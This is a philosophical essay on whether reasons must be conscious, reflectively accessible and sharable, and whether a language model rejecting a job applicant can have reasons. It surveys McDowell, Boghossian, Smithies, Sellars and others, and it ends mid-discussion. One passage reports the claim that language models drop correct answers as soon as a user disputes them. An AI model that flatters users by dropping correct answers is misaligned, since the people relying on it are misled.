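# Must reasons be conscious, open to reflection and sharable, and can an artificial system have them?

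## What a reason is, and three things that may be required of it

A reason is a consideration that bears on what to do or what to believe. People weigh reasons before they decide, cite them afterwards, and criticise one another for acting on bad ones. They ordinarily assume that someone who has a reason is aware of it, can put it into words and can defend it. Philosophers disagree about whether any of this is required. The disagreement now also matters in practice, because computer programs have begun to give justifications with their decisions.

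A woman applies to three firms for much the same job, which involves running a team of twelve. Ruth, a recruiter at the first firm, finds no post on the woman's CV in which she supervised anyone, rejects her and writes "no management experience" in the file. Owen, a recruiter at the second, reads the same CV and gets a strong feeling that she is wrong for the job. He rejects her too, and when a colleague asks why, he can only repeat that she seemed wrong. The third firm gives the CV to a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The model prints a rejection, followed by the same words Ruth wrote, "no management experience".

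### Favouring, motivating and explaining

An applicant's lack of management experience counts in favour of rejecting her for a job that consists largely of managing people. Philosophers call such a consideration a *normative reason*, and it counts whether or not anyone notices it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes these reasons as pro tanto, meaning that each counts for something but others may outweigh it. Here, ten years of outstanding technical work might outweigh the applicant's lack of management experience.

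A *motivating reason* is the consideration for which someone acts or believes something. In Ruth's case one consideration is both a normative and a motivating reason, since the lack of management experience favours the rejection and also moved her to make it. But suppose Ruth overlooked a second page of the CV, which listed three years as head of a department. Then her motivating reason was false and favoured nothing. The encyclopedia's example is Othello, who kills Desdemona in the light of her supposed infidelity. She has been faithful, so the supposed infidelity is not a normative reason for anything, and it would hardly favour murder even if it were real. Some philosophers would call it only an "apparent" reason. The fact that Othello *believes* she has been unfaithful explains the killing, and that fact is distinct from the supposed infidelity itself.

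That last item is an *explanatory reason*, which is anything that explains why something happened, including causes that nobody acted on as a reason. Ruth's failure to turn the page is one. The survey article *Epistemic Reasons II* describes a starker case, in which a brain lesion makes a woman called Jessie suddenly form groundless beliefs. The lesion is a reason *why* she has the beliefs, but she has no reason of her own for any of them. A sceptic about machine reasons thinks that a language model's output likewise has causes, but that the model has no reason of its own for any of it.

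In English it is easy to move from one kind of reason to another without noticing. Fogal, in *Deflationary Pluralism about Motivating Reasons*, gives a typical sentence form for each. "The reason why she was rejected is that..." introduces an explanatory reason, "Ruth's reason for rejecting her is that..." a motivating one, and "... is a reason to reject her" a normative one. On Fogal's view, all three help to answer some why-question, which is probably why the shift goes unnoticed. The possessive in the second form matters when the subject is a machine. There are clearly reasons why the model printed a rejection, but it is much less clear whether there is such a thing as *the model's* reason for the rejection. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) accordingly raises the question of whether explanations of AI systems should follow the pattern of explanatory or of motivating reasons in humans.

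We cannot settle whether a machine can have reasons just by deciding what sort of thing a motivating reason is. Most philosophers of action used to think that it is a mental state, in which case a system without mental states has none. Most now think that it is a fact or a proposition, something about the applicant and not about Ruth's mind. This makes it easier to say that a machine has reasons, but less so than it seems, because the fact about the applicant still has to influence the decision somehow. *Epistemic Reasons II* points out that whenever someone believes something for a reason, that person is also in some further mental state, whichever of the two we call the reason.

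### Having a reason and basing a decision on it

Ruth might have noticed the gap in the CV but rejected the applicant for another reason, such as sharing a surname with a man who once sued the firm. Ruth would then *have* a good reason for the rejection, the gap, but would not have acted on it. *Basing* is the relation between a belief or action and the reason it rests on, as opposed to a reason the person merely has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, philosophers generally hold that a belief is justified only if it is based on a reason.

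They agree less about what basing consists in. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, distinguishes four accounts:

- causal: the reason causes the belief, in the right way;
- doxastic: it seems to the believer that the reason is a good one for the belief;
- dispositional: the believer is disposed to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason;
- verbal: the reason is what the believer would offer in defence of the belief, if someone asked.

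These will usually agree for Ruth, but they can easily disagree for the model. Suppose a tester adds five years of management to the CV, runs the model again, and gets another rejection. On the dispositional account, the missing experience now seems unlikely to be the basis of the original decision, unless something else in the CV was also enough for a rejection. But if the tester asks about the original decision, the model may well print "no management experience" again, and the verbal account would count that as the basis.

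The causal account has its own difficulty, which is that something can help to cause a belief without being a reason for it. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, retold in the encyclopedia, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea, scalds his leg and forms the belief that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped to cause the belief about his leg, but it is no part of his evidence for it. The problem is extreme in a language model, because almost every word of the CV, including the applicant's postcode, has some influence on the output.

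Keith Lehrer attacked the causal account from the other side. He imagined a lawyer who believes his client innocent of a murder because of a card reading, and who then works out a complicated and correct argument for the client's innocence. The lawyer sees that the argument is sound, but emotion about the case is so strong that only his faith in the cards sustains his belief. Lehrer thought that the lawyer nevertheless knows through the argument that his client is innocent. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing. Goldman seems right, because an argument that makes no difference to whether the lawyer believes something does not seem to be his reason for believing it. If so, a sound justification printed beside a model's verdict is not the basis of the verdict merely because it is sound.

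*Epistemic Reasons II* sorts the conditions that philosophers have proposed for believing for a reason into three groups. The believer must represent the consideration, treat it as counting in favour of the belief, and hold the belief because of this, in a less accidental way than in the case of Sylvia and the tea. None of these conditions mentions experience, reflection or speech. Anyone who wants to require those would have to add them, or argue that nothing could really represent a consideration, or treat it as a reason, without them.

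### Consciousness, reflective access, sharability

The requirement that reasons be conscious is ambiguous. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) distinguished two notions that the word "consciousness" is used for. *Phenomenal consciousness* is felt experience. There is something it is like to be in a phenomenally conscious state, as there is with a toothache. *Access consciousness* is the availability of a state's content for report, reasoning and the control of action. Block gives report the least weight of the three, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

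He gives examples of each without the other. Someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. Block says she experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. His example of access without experience builds on blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but, when pressed to guess what is there, do well above chance. He imagines a "superblindsight" patient who has learned to prompt himself to guess, and so simply knows that there is an X in front of him without any visual experience of it. Block doubts that such patients exist, but his argument requires only that the case makes sense. More controversially, he thinks we can conceive of a robot that computes exactly as a person does but feels nothing.

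So requiring a machine's reasons to be conscious could mean requiring access or requiring felt experience, which are quite different. Access depends on what a system does with a content, and its definition does not exclude machines. But Block says that he cannot define felt experience without going in a circle, and can only point to examples.

*Reflective access* is the ability to identify one's reason and to assess whether it is a good one. It requires more than awareness of the thing that is one's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* distinguishes awareness of what is in fact the basis of one's belief from awareness *that* it is the basis. Suppose an odd phrase in the applicant's covering letter caused Owen's feeling. He may remember the phrase without knowing that it caused the feeling. He then has only the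 first sort of awareness, and is in no position to ask whether the phrase was a good reason to reject anyone.

A reason is *sharable* if its owner can state it to others and they can assess it as a reason. Ruth can state hers to her manager, who can reply that the job needs less supervision than Ruth supposes, or that the second page of the CV shows she is wrong. Philosophers in the tradition of Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom hold that reasons belong primarily to this kind of exchange.

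Having one of these capacities does not guarantee the others. Owen's hunch is vivid, but he cannot say what it is based on. A later edition of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses a more sympathetic case, from Amia Srinivasan. Nour, a British woman of Arab descent, comes away from a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist against Arabs. He is, and she has picked up on subtle cues without realizing it, but she cannot recall anything he did that would show it. Srinivasan holds that Nour *knows* that he is racist. Others would say that a conviction is not rational if the person who holds it can't support it, however reliable its source.

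A statement can also be sharable without any conscious experience behind it. The superblindsight patient can say something true about what is in front of him without visually experiencing it, and a language model can produce a sentence that others can assess, though most people suppose it has no experience at all. But producing words that would express a reason is different from having that reason. If a temp copies "no management experience" from Ruth's notes into a rejection letter, anyone can assess the sentence, but the reason is still Ruth's.

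Each requirement also has a strict version, which demands using a capacity, and a lenient version, which demands only having it. Ruth, on her ninetieth CV of the day, does not pause to examine her reasons, but she could if someone stopped her. The strict version would disqualify her, and it would also rule out most of what people know as knowledge. The earlier edition of the encyclopedia entry rejects the strict version for knowledge, observing that someone who learned at school that Illinois was Abraham Lincoln's home state is not now aware of how she knows it. The definition of access consciousness is already lenient. Block defines it in terms of content "poised" for use in reasoning, which Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, interprets as being disposed to use that content in a certain way.

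Even the lenient version doesn't settle whether Owen needs access to the particular reason behind his hunch or only a general ability to reflect on his reasons. As an adult with ordinary powers of self-criticism, he has the general ability, but he can't use it for this decision. So his hunch can rest on a reason of his only if the general ability is enough.

### The person and the parts

We can ask whether Owen responded to the odd phrase or whether only something in his brain did. Daniel Dennett introduced this distinction in 1969, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains it by what we attribute a capacity to. When we say that Ruth judged the applicant unsuitable, we attribute the judgement to Ruth. When a vision scientist says that Ruth's early visual system judges depth from the difference between her two eyes' images, the scientist attributes the judgement to a part of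 her. A *subpersonal state* is a state of some part of a person's processing that we do not attribute to the person as a whole. Motivating reasons are supposed to be the person's, so if only subpersonal processing lay behind the rejection, Owen had no reason of his own for it, though there was a reason why he made it.

Which states belong to a person, rather than just to the person's machinery, is contested. One proposal is that the person must be consciously aware of the state. The encyclopedia's counterexample is that most people believe oranges are not green without ever having considered the matter. The rival proposal is that a state belongs to the person if it is suitably integrated with what the person does, as when someone told to pick out only green fruit leaves the oranges alone. Suppose Owen was reacting to the applicant's foreign-sounding name. His bias belongs to him if a state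 need only guide his behaviour to count as his, but it is merely a fact about his machinery if the state must be open to introspection and endorsement.

The word "person" is ambiguous here. Some philosophers use it to mean a rational, reflective agent whom others can hold responsible, and in that sense infants, animals and artificial systems have no personal level. Most cognitive scientists use it to mean only the individual or system as a whole, and they readily attribute language competence to an AI system. In this looser sense, we can at least ask whether a state inside a language model belongs to the model as a whole.

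### What the model does, and the question about it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates every token's list, drawing on the tokens before it. The settings for this arithmetic come from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts them, at first so that the model predicts human writing better, and later so that it gives the kind of answer its developers want. The intermediate numbers are the model's *internal activations*. From the last layer, the program calculates a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many models write a *chain of thought* before they answer, which is intermediate text where a model might list what the job demands and compare it with the CV. Later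 tokens depend on earlier ones, so this text can shape the answer, but it is more output, not a transcript of the activations. Whether it is *faithful*, meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer, has to be tested by experiment. If the model writes the rejection first and "no management experience" second, those words came too late to influence the rejection, although activations that preceded both may have carried the same information.

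Suppose a system lacks some or all of the three capacities, and someone says "its reason for rejecting her was that she had no management experience". The sentence might be literally true, in the same sense as it is of Ruth. It might be a useful figure of speech, like saying that a thermostat wants the room at twenty degrees, which helps people predict the thermostat without implying that it has wants. Or the speaker might be confusing something that merely explains the output with something the system acted on.

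Each of these views, or something close to it, has defenders. Eva Schmidt, in a talk listed in Leipzig University's *Philosophisches Kolloquium* (2024), argued with three co-authors that it can be fitting to explain an AI system's outputs by the system's own practical reasons. "Fitting" could mean either that such an explanation is literally true or that it is a good figure of speech. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* denies that the usual techniques for explaining a model's classifications reveal the model's reasons for them. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and holds that systems built on optimisation imitate rational commitment without having it.

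By contrast, *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that current language models already show some *reasons-responsiveness*, the disposition to act or judge differently when the relevant reasons are different, because no model could get through a demanding conversation without tracking what its user wants. That may be so, but those are the user's reasons, and a system might track them without having any of its own. *Artificial Persons* (2026) proposes that if we can tell when a system is *not* acting for a given reason, we can presumably tell when it is. This inference seems hasty. I can be quite sure that a thermostat isn't switching off the heating to save money, but it doesn't follow that it acts for some other reason.

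Owen's case makes it hard to reach a quick verdict either way. He cannot identify what moved him or state it to anyone, yet few people would conclude that he is the kind of thing that has no reasons. Someone who denies that the model has reasons because it cannot identify or state what moved it must also deny that Owen had reasons for his decision, or find a difference between Owen and the model that lies outside the decision itself.

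## The view that a reason must be open to its owner's consciousness and reflection

Some philosophers would deny that Owen had a reason for rejecting the applicant. There was a reason why he did it, but on their view a consideration that he can neither identify nor assess is not *his* reason. They would say the same about anything that influences a language model without the model being able to recognise it. The view draws on how people ordinarily ask for reasons, and philosophers have given at least four arguments for it. The arguments do not all support the same requirement, and only Declan Smithies's makes felt experience necessary.

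### Asking "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Suppose a colleague asks Ruth why she is drumming her fingers on the desk. If she says that she wasn't aware of it, that she found out only by hearing the noise, or that she has a tremor, she rejects the question, and the drumming was not intentional. But if she answers "no particular reason", she does not reject the question. Anscombe compares this to answering "none" when asked how much money you have in your pocket.

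As Roessler puts it in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, the question presupposes that people know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. In an example he adapts from Sartre, you are absorbed in counting your cigarettes and not thinking about yourself, but if someone asks what you are doing, you can say at once that you are counting them.

This condition is weaker than the view needs, and Owen meets it. He knows that he is rejecting the applicant, and "she seemed wrong" is an answer to Anscombe's question, though a poor one. He doesn't know what about her moved him, but the question doesn't presuppose that he does.

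Wittgenstein came closer to the view in the *Blue Book*, which he dictated to students in 1933–34. He said that we conjecture causes and may need experiments to confirm them, but that people normally give their own reasons without conjecture. He also compared giving a reason to describing a route to the action, either the one actually taken or just one that leads to the same place. If Owen, under pressure from his colleague, now spots the gap in the CV and cites it, he is describing a route he did not take.

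Reasons may still be causes. On Donald Davidson's model, which Schlosser discusses in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, someone acts for a reason when a desire and a belief make sense of the action and also cause it in the right way. If that is right, Ruth's statement of her reason is partly a claim about causes, and she could be wrong about it, however easily it comes to her. So the ease with which people give reasons suggests that reasons are usually open to their owners, but not that they have to be.

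Ordinary usage is also less strict than this view. The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people explain unintentional behaviour, such as tripping, by its causes, and intentional behaviour mostly by what the agent believed or wanted. In 2019 Maartje de Graaf and Malle compared people's explanations of human and robot behaviour and found that people used the same kinds for both, including reasons, though at somewhat different rates. People evidently do not reserve reason explanations for beings they know to be conscious. But this is evidence about how people talk, and someone who says that a robot turned left because it wanted to avoid a chair may mean it no more literally than someone who says that a thermostat wants to keep the room warm.

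### Stepping back from an impulse

*Agent and Person* traces John McDowell's argument through his paper "Conceptual Capacities in Perception". The argument starts from the difference between responding to something that is a reason and responding to it *as* a reason. McDowell accepts that a dog that runs from danger is responding to something that is in fact a reason for running. A human being who feels the urge to run can also step back from it and ask whether this danger is reason enough. If she then runs, she determines for herself what to do. McDowell thinks that one cannot respond to a reason as a reason without being able to recognise it as one. He does not insist that she stop and reflect, which could be unwise if the danger is a bear, because it "is enough that one could."

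This argument supports the lenient version of reflective access. It also supports sharability, because McDowell holds that the ability to step back comes with command of a language. The argument does not depend on what it feels like to run from a bear.

McDowell seems to concede too much about the dog. If the dog responds to reasons, though not as reasons, then reflection is necessary only for a special way of responding to them. Hofmann (2024) makes a similar point in *Rationality and Reflection*. He suggests that being able to recognise one's reason as a reason might just be a special way of *having* it, and might matter for something else, such as whether others can hold one responsible. According to Hofmann, nothing McDowell says rules this out.

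In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argues that a reflective agent acts on a consideration only by endorsing it. Suppose Ruth is tired and feels a strong urge to reject the next applicant, whoever it is. As long as she merely has the urge, she may act on it without reflecting. But once she notices it and asks whether to act on it, the urge cannot settle the question, because it is what she is asking about. She has to decide whether anything here is a reason to reject the applicant, and if she decides that something is, she has endorsed it.

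This is persuasive about someone who has raised the question. But Ruth makes most of her ninety decisions without raising it, and it would be odd to say that she makes them for no reason. So Korsgaard's argument needs a form of endorsement without deliberation. Schlosser proposes that acting for a reason involves *taking something as a reason*, which people can do without conscious deliberation. Pete sees thick clouds and picks up his umbrella, probably out of habit. Sue jumps into a river because a child is drowning, and has no time to weigh anything. Both take something as their reason. Schlosser thinks that a desire and a belief are not enough, because someone may act on them while seeing nothing good in what he does. An example may be a man who checks his phone at a funeral because he wants to know the football score.

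Schlosser also denies that subliminal influences are an agent's reasons. Suppose the odd phrase in the covering letter was a boast about ignoring instructions, and that it influenced Owen without his realising. Something in Owen's mind would then explain the rejection, and even make it look sensible. But Owen did not take the boast as a reason, so on Schlosser's account it was not one of his reasons.

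Matthew Boyle's work, which Roessler discusses, suggests that Owen would not have it as his reason even if a psychologist told him about it afterwards. In one example, an expert on international affairs believes that a world war is coming. When someone asks how she knows that she believes this, she replies that she has just judged that war is coming, and that this is good evidence of her belief because people's judgements usually express their beliefs. Boyle says that he would then want "to speak to the believer herself, not just to her biographer". The expert treats her belief as a fact she has discovered about herself, when it was up to her to make up her mind about the war. In the same way, Owen could learn that boastful phrases put him off, and predict his own rejections quite accurately, without ever considering whether a boast is a good reason to reject someone.

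### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Paul Boghossian argues that to infer a conclusion, one must take one's premises to support it, a requirement called the *taking condition*. He describes a highly strung man who, whenever he thinks that he is having so much fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second because of its content, but the fun doesn't seem to the man to be evidence of the suffering. Boghossian therefore holds that the man has not inferred anything.

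In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea compares this with an example from Michael Dummett. A student may understand every line of a mathematical proof but not see why one of them follows from those before it. If someone drilled her to write that line anyway, she would produce valid proofs without appreciating that they were valid. Ruth and Owen differ in a similar way. It seems to Ruth that the demands of the job and the gap in the CV support her conclusion that the applicant is unsuitable, whereas Owen's conclusion just comes to mind.

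The taking condition requires a thinker to have some awareness that one thing supports another. By itself, it does not require her to be able to assess whether she is right about that, or to tell anyone. What else it requires depends on what taking is, and philosophers disagree about whether inference needs taking at all. Susanna Siegel, for instance, argues that people can make inferences without this self-awareness.

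### Understanding and felt experience

In *The Rationality of Deductive Inference*, Smithies asks what is missing from a machine that Jerry Fodor described. The machine transforms symbols only according to their shapes, but its designer has built it to turn one symbol into another only if the sentences they express stand in the right logical relation, such as that of premises to a valid conclusion. Smithies thinks someone could build this machine without building a thinker that makes rational inferences.

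John Searle discussed a similar case, the Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. Searle thought that the symbols in this process are not really about anything. Smithies disagrees. He argues that if a system's states, conscious or not, make a systematic difference to what it does, we may have to treat them as being about things in order to explain its behaviour. The man does lack understanding of the symbols, and Smithies finds it much more plausible that understanding requires consciousness than that aboutness does.

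He then turns to Bill Brewer's argument that rational inference requires a conscious appreciation of why the conclusion follows. Someone who follows a proof with understanding has some sense of why she is right to believe its conclusion. Without this, her beliefs might still match the proof, but each would come to her as a hunch. From her own point of view, it would be a matter of luck if the belief were true, so the belief would not be rational.

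In this paper Smithies admits that the claim that understanding requires consciousness still needs a sharper statement and a principled explanation. In later work he defends the more general thesis that phenomenal consciousness determines which beliefs a person has justification to hold. One of his main cases is blindsight, in which visual information guides the patient's guess that there is an X in front of him. Smithies holds that this information does not justify the patient in believing that there is an X, because he has no experience of one.

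Reliabilists, who think that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, will reply that a good enough guesser is justified. But even if Smithies is right, his thesis is about justification, and people often believe and do things for bad reasons. Othello's reason for killing Desdemona did not justify the killing, but it was still his reason. To show that a creature without experience has no motivating reasons, one would also need the premise that only a creature capable of justified belief can believe anything for a reason, even a bad one. That premise is fairly plausible, since it is hard to see how anything could reason badly if it were incapable of reasoning well. But someone who thinks that machines have reasons will want an argument for it.

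### The regress

The taking condition runs into trouble if taking is itself a judgement. Suppose Ruth believes:

1. The job consists largely of managing people.
2. The applicant has never managed anyone.

She is about to conclude that the applicant is unsuitable. If taking is a judgement, she also has to judge:

3. (1) and (2) support the conclusion that the applicant is unsuitable.

But if (3) is now one of her premises, she must also judge that (1), (2) and (3) together support her conclusion. This fourth judgement requires a fifth, and so on without end, so she never reaches a decision about the applicant. Lewis Carroll published a version of this puzzle in 1895.

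Smithies describes a related regress about rationality. It is hard to see how (3) could help make Ruth's conclusion rational unless (3) were rational too. So she needs a reason for (3), and on the view in question she must recognise it as a reason, which takes another rational judgement. Smithies allows that an endless hierarchy of such judgements may not be strictly vicious, but it is very implausible that one belief about one CV depends on it.

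Explaining why the simplest inferences are valid also involves a circle. *Modus ponens* is the rule that takes us from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q", and the natural explanation of why it is valid uses modus ponens. Boghossian has argued that it would not help if people could directly see that the rule is valid. The thinker would still need another inference to apply that insight to the case in hand, reasoning that every inference of this form is valid, that this inference has the form, and that it is therefore valid.

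These arguments refute the idea that every inference rests on a judgement, itself made for reasons, that the premises support the conclusion. They do not refute the taking condition if taking can be something other than such a judgement.

On Brewer's account, being in a state that gives you a reason already includes recognising it as a reason, so there is no extra belief to justify. Smithies objects that the state would have to be partly about itself, which is obscure and perhaps incoherent. He has more sympathy for a weaker proposal, which Christopher Peacocke also defends. On this view, someone who understands an argument consciously appreciates that the conclusion follows, and need not think about her own beliefs or reasons. But as Smithies says, neither Brewer nor Peacocke explains much about what this appreciation consists in.

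Boghossian answers that the taking is a tacit belief. It stays in the background, as a goal can guide someone's thinking without being on her mind, but the reasoner can state it if someone challenges her inference. On this account, the taking condition supports a lenient form of both reflective access and sharability. Shea doubts it for two reasons. A background belief cannot explain why an ordinary inference seems so different, at the time, from the leap from fun to suffering. And many competent adults who haven't studied philosophy might be unable, if asked, to justify a step that depends on "if" or "and".

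A further difficulty is that the tacit belief has to move Ruth from her premises to her conclusion without acting as another premise. If a background state can do this, it is no longer clear why it has to be a belief about what supports what.

### A feeling in place of a judgement

Shea proposes something less intellectual than a belief, a *feeling of reliability* that accompanies the step from premises to conclusion. Psychologists have found comparable feelings in other kinds of thinking. In a typical experiment, people watch moving dots, judge whether more are moving left or right, and say how confident they are. Their confidence is a broadly reliable guide to whether they are right, and it affects whether they will pay for more information.

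Experiments on reasoning have found that people get a "feeling of rightness" about their answers to puzzles. The stronger the feeling, the less they go on to think about the answer. But wrong answers can also feel right. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, ten cents feels like the right price for the ball to many people, but the correct answer is five cents.

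Shea illustrates the feeling by comparing two inferences about cards. In the first, if a card is green at the top then it is red at the bottom; this card is green at the top; so it is red at the bottom. Most people make this inference easily. In the second, if a card is blue at the top then it is yellow at the bottom; this card is not yellow at the bottom; so it is not blue at the top. This inference is equally valid, but most people make it less easily. Shea thinks that the feeling comes to track, roughly, how reliable a pattern of inference is. It weakens when a pattern leads people into contradictions or failed predictions, or when others resist their conclusions.

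The feeling of reliability stops the regress because it is not a judgement and its owner needs no reason for having it. It only has to be reliable enough to be useful. Shea presents the feeling as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. The experiments measure people's confidence in perceptual decisions, memories and conclusions, not in the step from premises to a conclusion.

If the feeling exists, it provides much less than most defenders of the view wanted. The same feeling can accompany quite different inferences, and it does not reveal what it is about, so Ruth cannot learn from it what her reason is or whether it is a good one. Shea accepts this and says that full epistemic responsibility also requires concepts such as belief and justification, and the ability to deliberate with them.

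The feeling may not have to be *felt*, either. Its job is to make the thinker more or less ready to draw a conclusion, and sometimes to make her stop and think. An unfelt signal with the same causes and effects would seem to do this just as well. Shea says that people can reflect only on what is conscious, which is why nobody can reason with their own visual system about an illusion. But being available for reflection is a matter of access consciousness, in Block's sense, and showing that it requires felt experience would take a further argument.

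### What an unused capacity adds

McDowell has a simpler way to avoid the regress. If Ruth need only be *able* to recognise her reason, she can draw her conclusion first and examine it later, or never. Someone could always ask her to examine the examination, but she doesn't have to complete infinitely many examinations before she can reject anyone.

Hofmann asks what the ability contributes when nobody uses it. A bridge is safe because of the weight it could carry, even if nothing heavy ever crosses it. But a football team wins because of the goals it scores, not the goals it could have scored. It is unclear whether responding to a reason depends on what someone could do, as safety depends on what the bridge could carry, or only on what they actually do, as winning does. Hofmann finds no answer in McDowell.

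Roessler's discussion of the cigarettes suggests one. You can say straight away what you are doing because you are putting into words the intention that was guiding you all along. Roessler thinks the capacities behind this self-knowledge are part of the capacity to act intentionally. If so, the ability to reflect helps shape the action even when you do not reflect. This seems right about counting cigarettes, though it is less help with Owen, who can say what he was doing but not what led him to do it.

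*Detachment, Involvement, and Rationality* (2007) raises a different objection, that people do many things for no reason, whereas McDowell suggests that they always have one. McDowell may have overstated his case, but a requirement on what can count as someone's reason does not imply that people always have one. Anscombe's "no particular reason" is still a good answer for someone who can reflect.

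Hofmann's main objection is that people often lack even the ability to recognise their reasons. Suppose Ruth sees a grey folder and comes to believe that it is grey. On Hofmann's reading of McDowell, her reason is her seeing the folder to be grey. To recognise that reason, she must be able to tell that she is seeing a grey folder and not suffering an illusion. But that depends partly on processing in her visual system that she cannot inspect, and she can tell by introspection only that the folder *looks* grey. She might appeal to what she knows about the lighting, but she knows about the lighting by looking, so the same problem arises. She might ask a colleague, but then seeing would no longer be an independent source of knowledge.

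Hofmann thinks it does not help to say that her reason is the greyness of the folder rather than her seeing it. To recognise the greyness as a reason, she would already have to know that the folder is grey, which is the knowledge the reason was supposed to give her.

This objection seems less decisive than Hofmann thinks. He argues that because Ruth would not notice anything wrong in an illusion, she cannot tell that she is seeing the folder properly even when she is. By the same reasoning, she could not tell that the folder is grey, since she would not notice if she were wrong about that either, but Hofmann thinks she can know this. McDowell regards perception as a capacity that, when it works, lets her know both that the folder is grey and that she knows it by seeing. The objection is more damaging to someone who thinks introspection alone gives us access to our reasons.

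But Hofmann is surely right that people need something other than reflection to get from their reasons to their conclusions. He calls it a skill. As Carroll's puzzle showed, the ability to inspect one's inferences cannot be what makes them happen. McDowell's defenders can accept this and still hold that people with this skill respond to reasons *as* reasons only if they could also step back and question the conclusions it leads them to.

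### Conditional conclusions about machines

Nobody has settled whether any present AI system is conscious, so the view has only conditional implications for these systems. If reasons require felt experience and language models have none, then "no management experience" was not the model's reason for rejecting the applicant, however much the gap in the CV contributed to the output. If a model does have felt experience, it meets that requirement, but the experience would not by itself give it reflective access to anything.

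Lowe argues in *Why we should be talking about zombie reasoning* that AI systems do not really reason. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that looks and acts just like a person but has no inner life. Lowe thinks this describes AI systems, which produce the outputs a reasoning person would, and that we should call what they do "zombie reasoning". She asks us to imagine that an evil scientist removes someone's self-awareness for five minutes and manipulates their brain into receiving and ordering some signals, producing a neat set of conclusions. She expects us to deny that this person reasoned, just as we would deny it of someone whose leg jumps when a doctor taps their knee.

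These cases change too much at once. The scientist takes away your self-awareness but also takes over the process, which alone might explain why you don't seem to be the one reasoning. The knee jerk isn't sensitive to any consideration. A reader raises a similar objection in a comment on the essay, and adds that we say other people are reasoning without being able to check whether they have experiences. A better test would remove only the experience and keep your sensitivity to evidence, and it is much less obvious what to say about that case.

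Lowe also switches between felt experience and self-awareness as though they came together. The distinction matters for her claim that someone who reasons about whether to kill, and then kills, can be blamed in a way that a thing incapable of reasoning never could be. That seems true, but apparently because he could have examined the plan and rejected it, not because of how it felt to think it over.

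Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, distinguishes experience from *reflective self-consciousness*. He holds that experience includes a minimal awareness of being present in what one undergoes. Reflective self-consciousness is the ability to make up one's own mind, which involves committing oneself to a claim, standing behind it, and taking it back if one finds it is false. Rousse proposes four requirements that an artificial system would have to meet to have something like this ability.

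Suppose a recruitment system reports on Monday that an applicant has no management experience. On Tuesday someone uploads the missing second page of her CV, which lists three years as head of a department. To meet Rousse's conditions, the system must still treat Monday's report as a claim it made and may have to defend, not merely as old text. It must register that the new page conflicts with that claim. It must be driven to resolve the conflict by an orientation towards the truth, not by a tendency to produce whatever will satisfy the user. Finally, it must revise what it takes to be the case because it was wrong, and the revision must last without its developers having to retrain it.

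Rousse thinks that current language models clearly fail. He says they often give way as soon as a user disputes a correct answer, and that training that rewards deference encourages this. In his view, a model that prints "You are right, I was mistaken" is only producing a suitable reply. This part of his case is not very strong, because giving way is a matter of degree and depends on how developers train a model, and plenty of people give way under pressure without ceasing to have beliefs. Developers could also add a store of past claims and a program that checks new documents against it, which would partly provide the memory and conflict detection that Rousse asks for.

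A more serious demand is that a system revise a claim *because* the claim was wrong. Rousse insists that this requires more than one state causing another. He says that a system with real commitments would sometimes keep a claim under challenge when the evidence supported it. But developers could presumably train a model to do that too, and he does not explain how we would then tell a commitment from an imitation of one.

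Rousse takes seriously the possibility, which he credits to Eric Schwitzgebel and Peter Railton, that a system could meet these requirements and feel nothing. If they are right, one of Lowe's zombies might respond to reasons in the way that matters to McDowell and Korsgaard. But Rousse also says that such a system could not "give a damn", because without experience it would not care about being wrong, and he had earlier counted giving a damn about what is so as part of being answerable for one's beliefs. It is hard to maintain both that the system could meet the requirements and that it could not give a damn. If caring about the truth requires feeling, a system without experience fails his third requirement, and Lowe's conclusion follows. If it does not, we need an account of what it is for a system that feels nothing to care about the truth, and Rousse's paper does not give one.

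Better self-monitoring alone would not meet Rousse's requirements. Suppose engineers gave the model at the third firm an accurate way of reading its own internal activations, so that it could report exactly which features of the CV had led to the rejection. The report would be useful to the applicant, but by Boyle's standard the model would only be reporting on itself. To have reflective access to its reason, it would also have to assess whether those features were a good reason to reject her, and be able to change its decision if they were not.

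## The view that reasons exist only where they can be asked for and given

McDowell holds that the ability to step back from an impulse comes with command of a language. Sellars and Brandom give language a larger role. They hold that a consideration is a reason because people can ask for it, offer it and criticize it, and that someone who reflects in private is doing alone what she first learned to do with others.

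### Thermometers and parrots

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars asks what it takes for the remark "This is green" to express knowledge. He thinks it takes more than the speaker's tendency to say it when, and only when, she is looking at something green in normal light. That tendency alone would put her remark on a level with a thermometer reading.

Sellars agrees that her remark must have *authority*, in the sense that others can infer from it that something green is there. A good thermometer has this sort of authority about temperature. But he says that she must also recognise this authority, which means knowing that her saying "This is green" in normal light is a reliable sign of something green. A thermometer doesn't know anything about its readings, so it doesn't know the temperature, however accurate it is.

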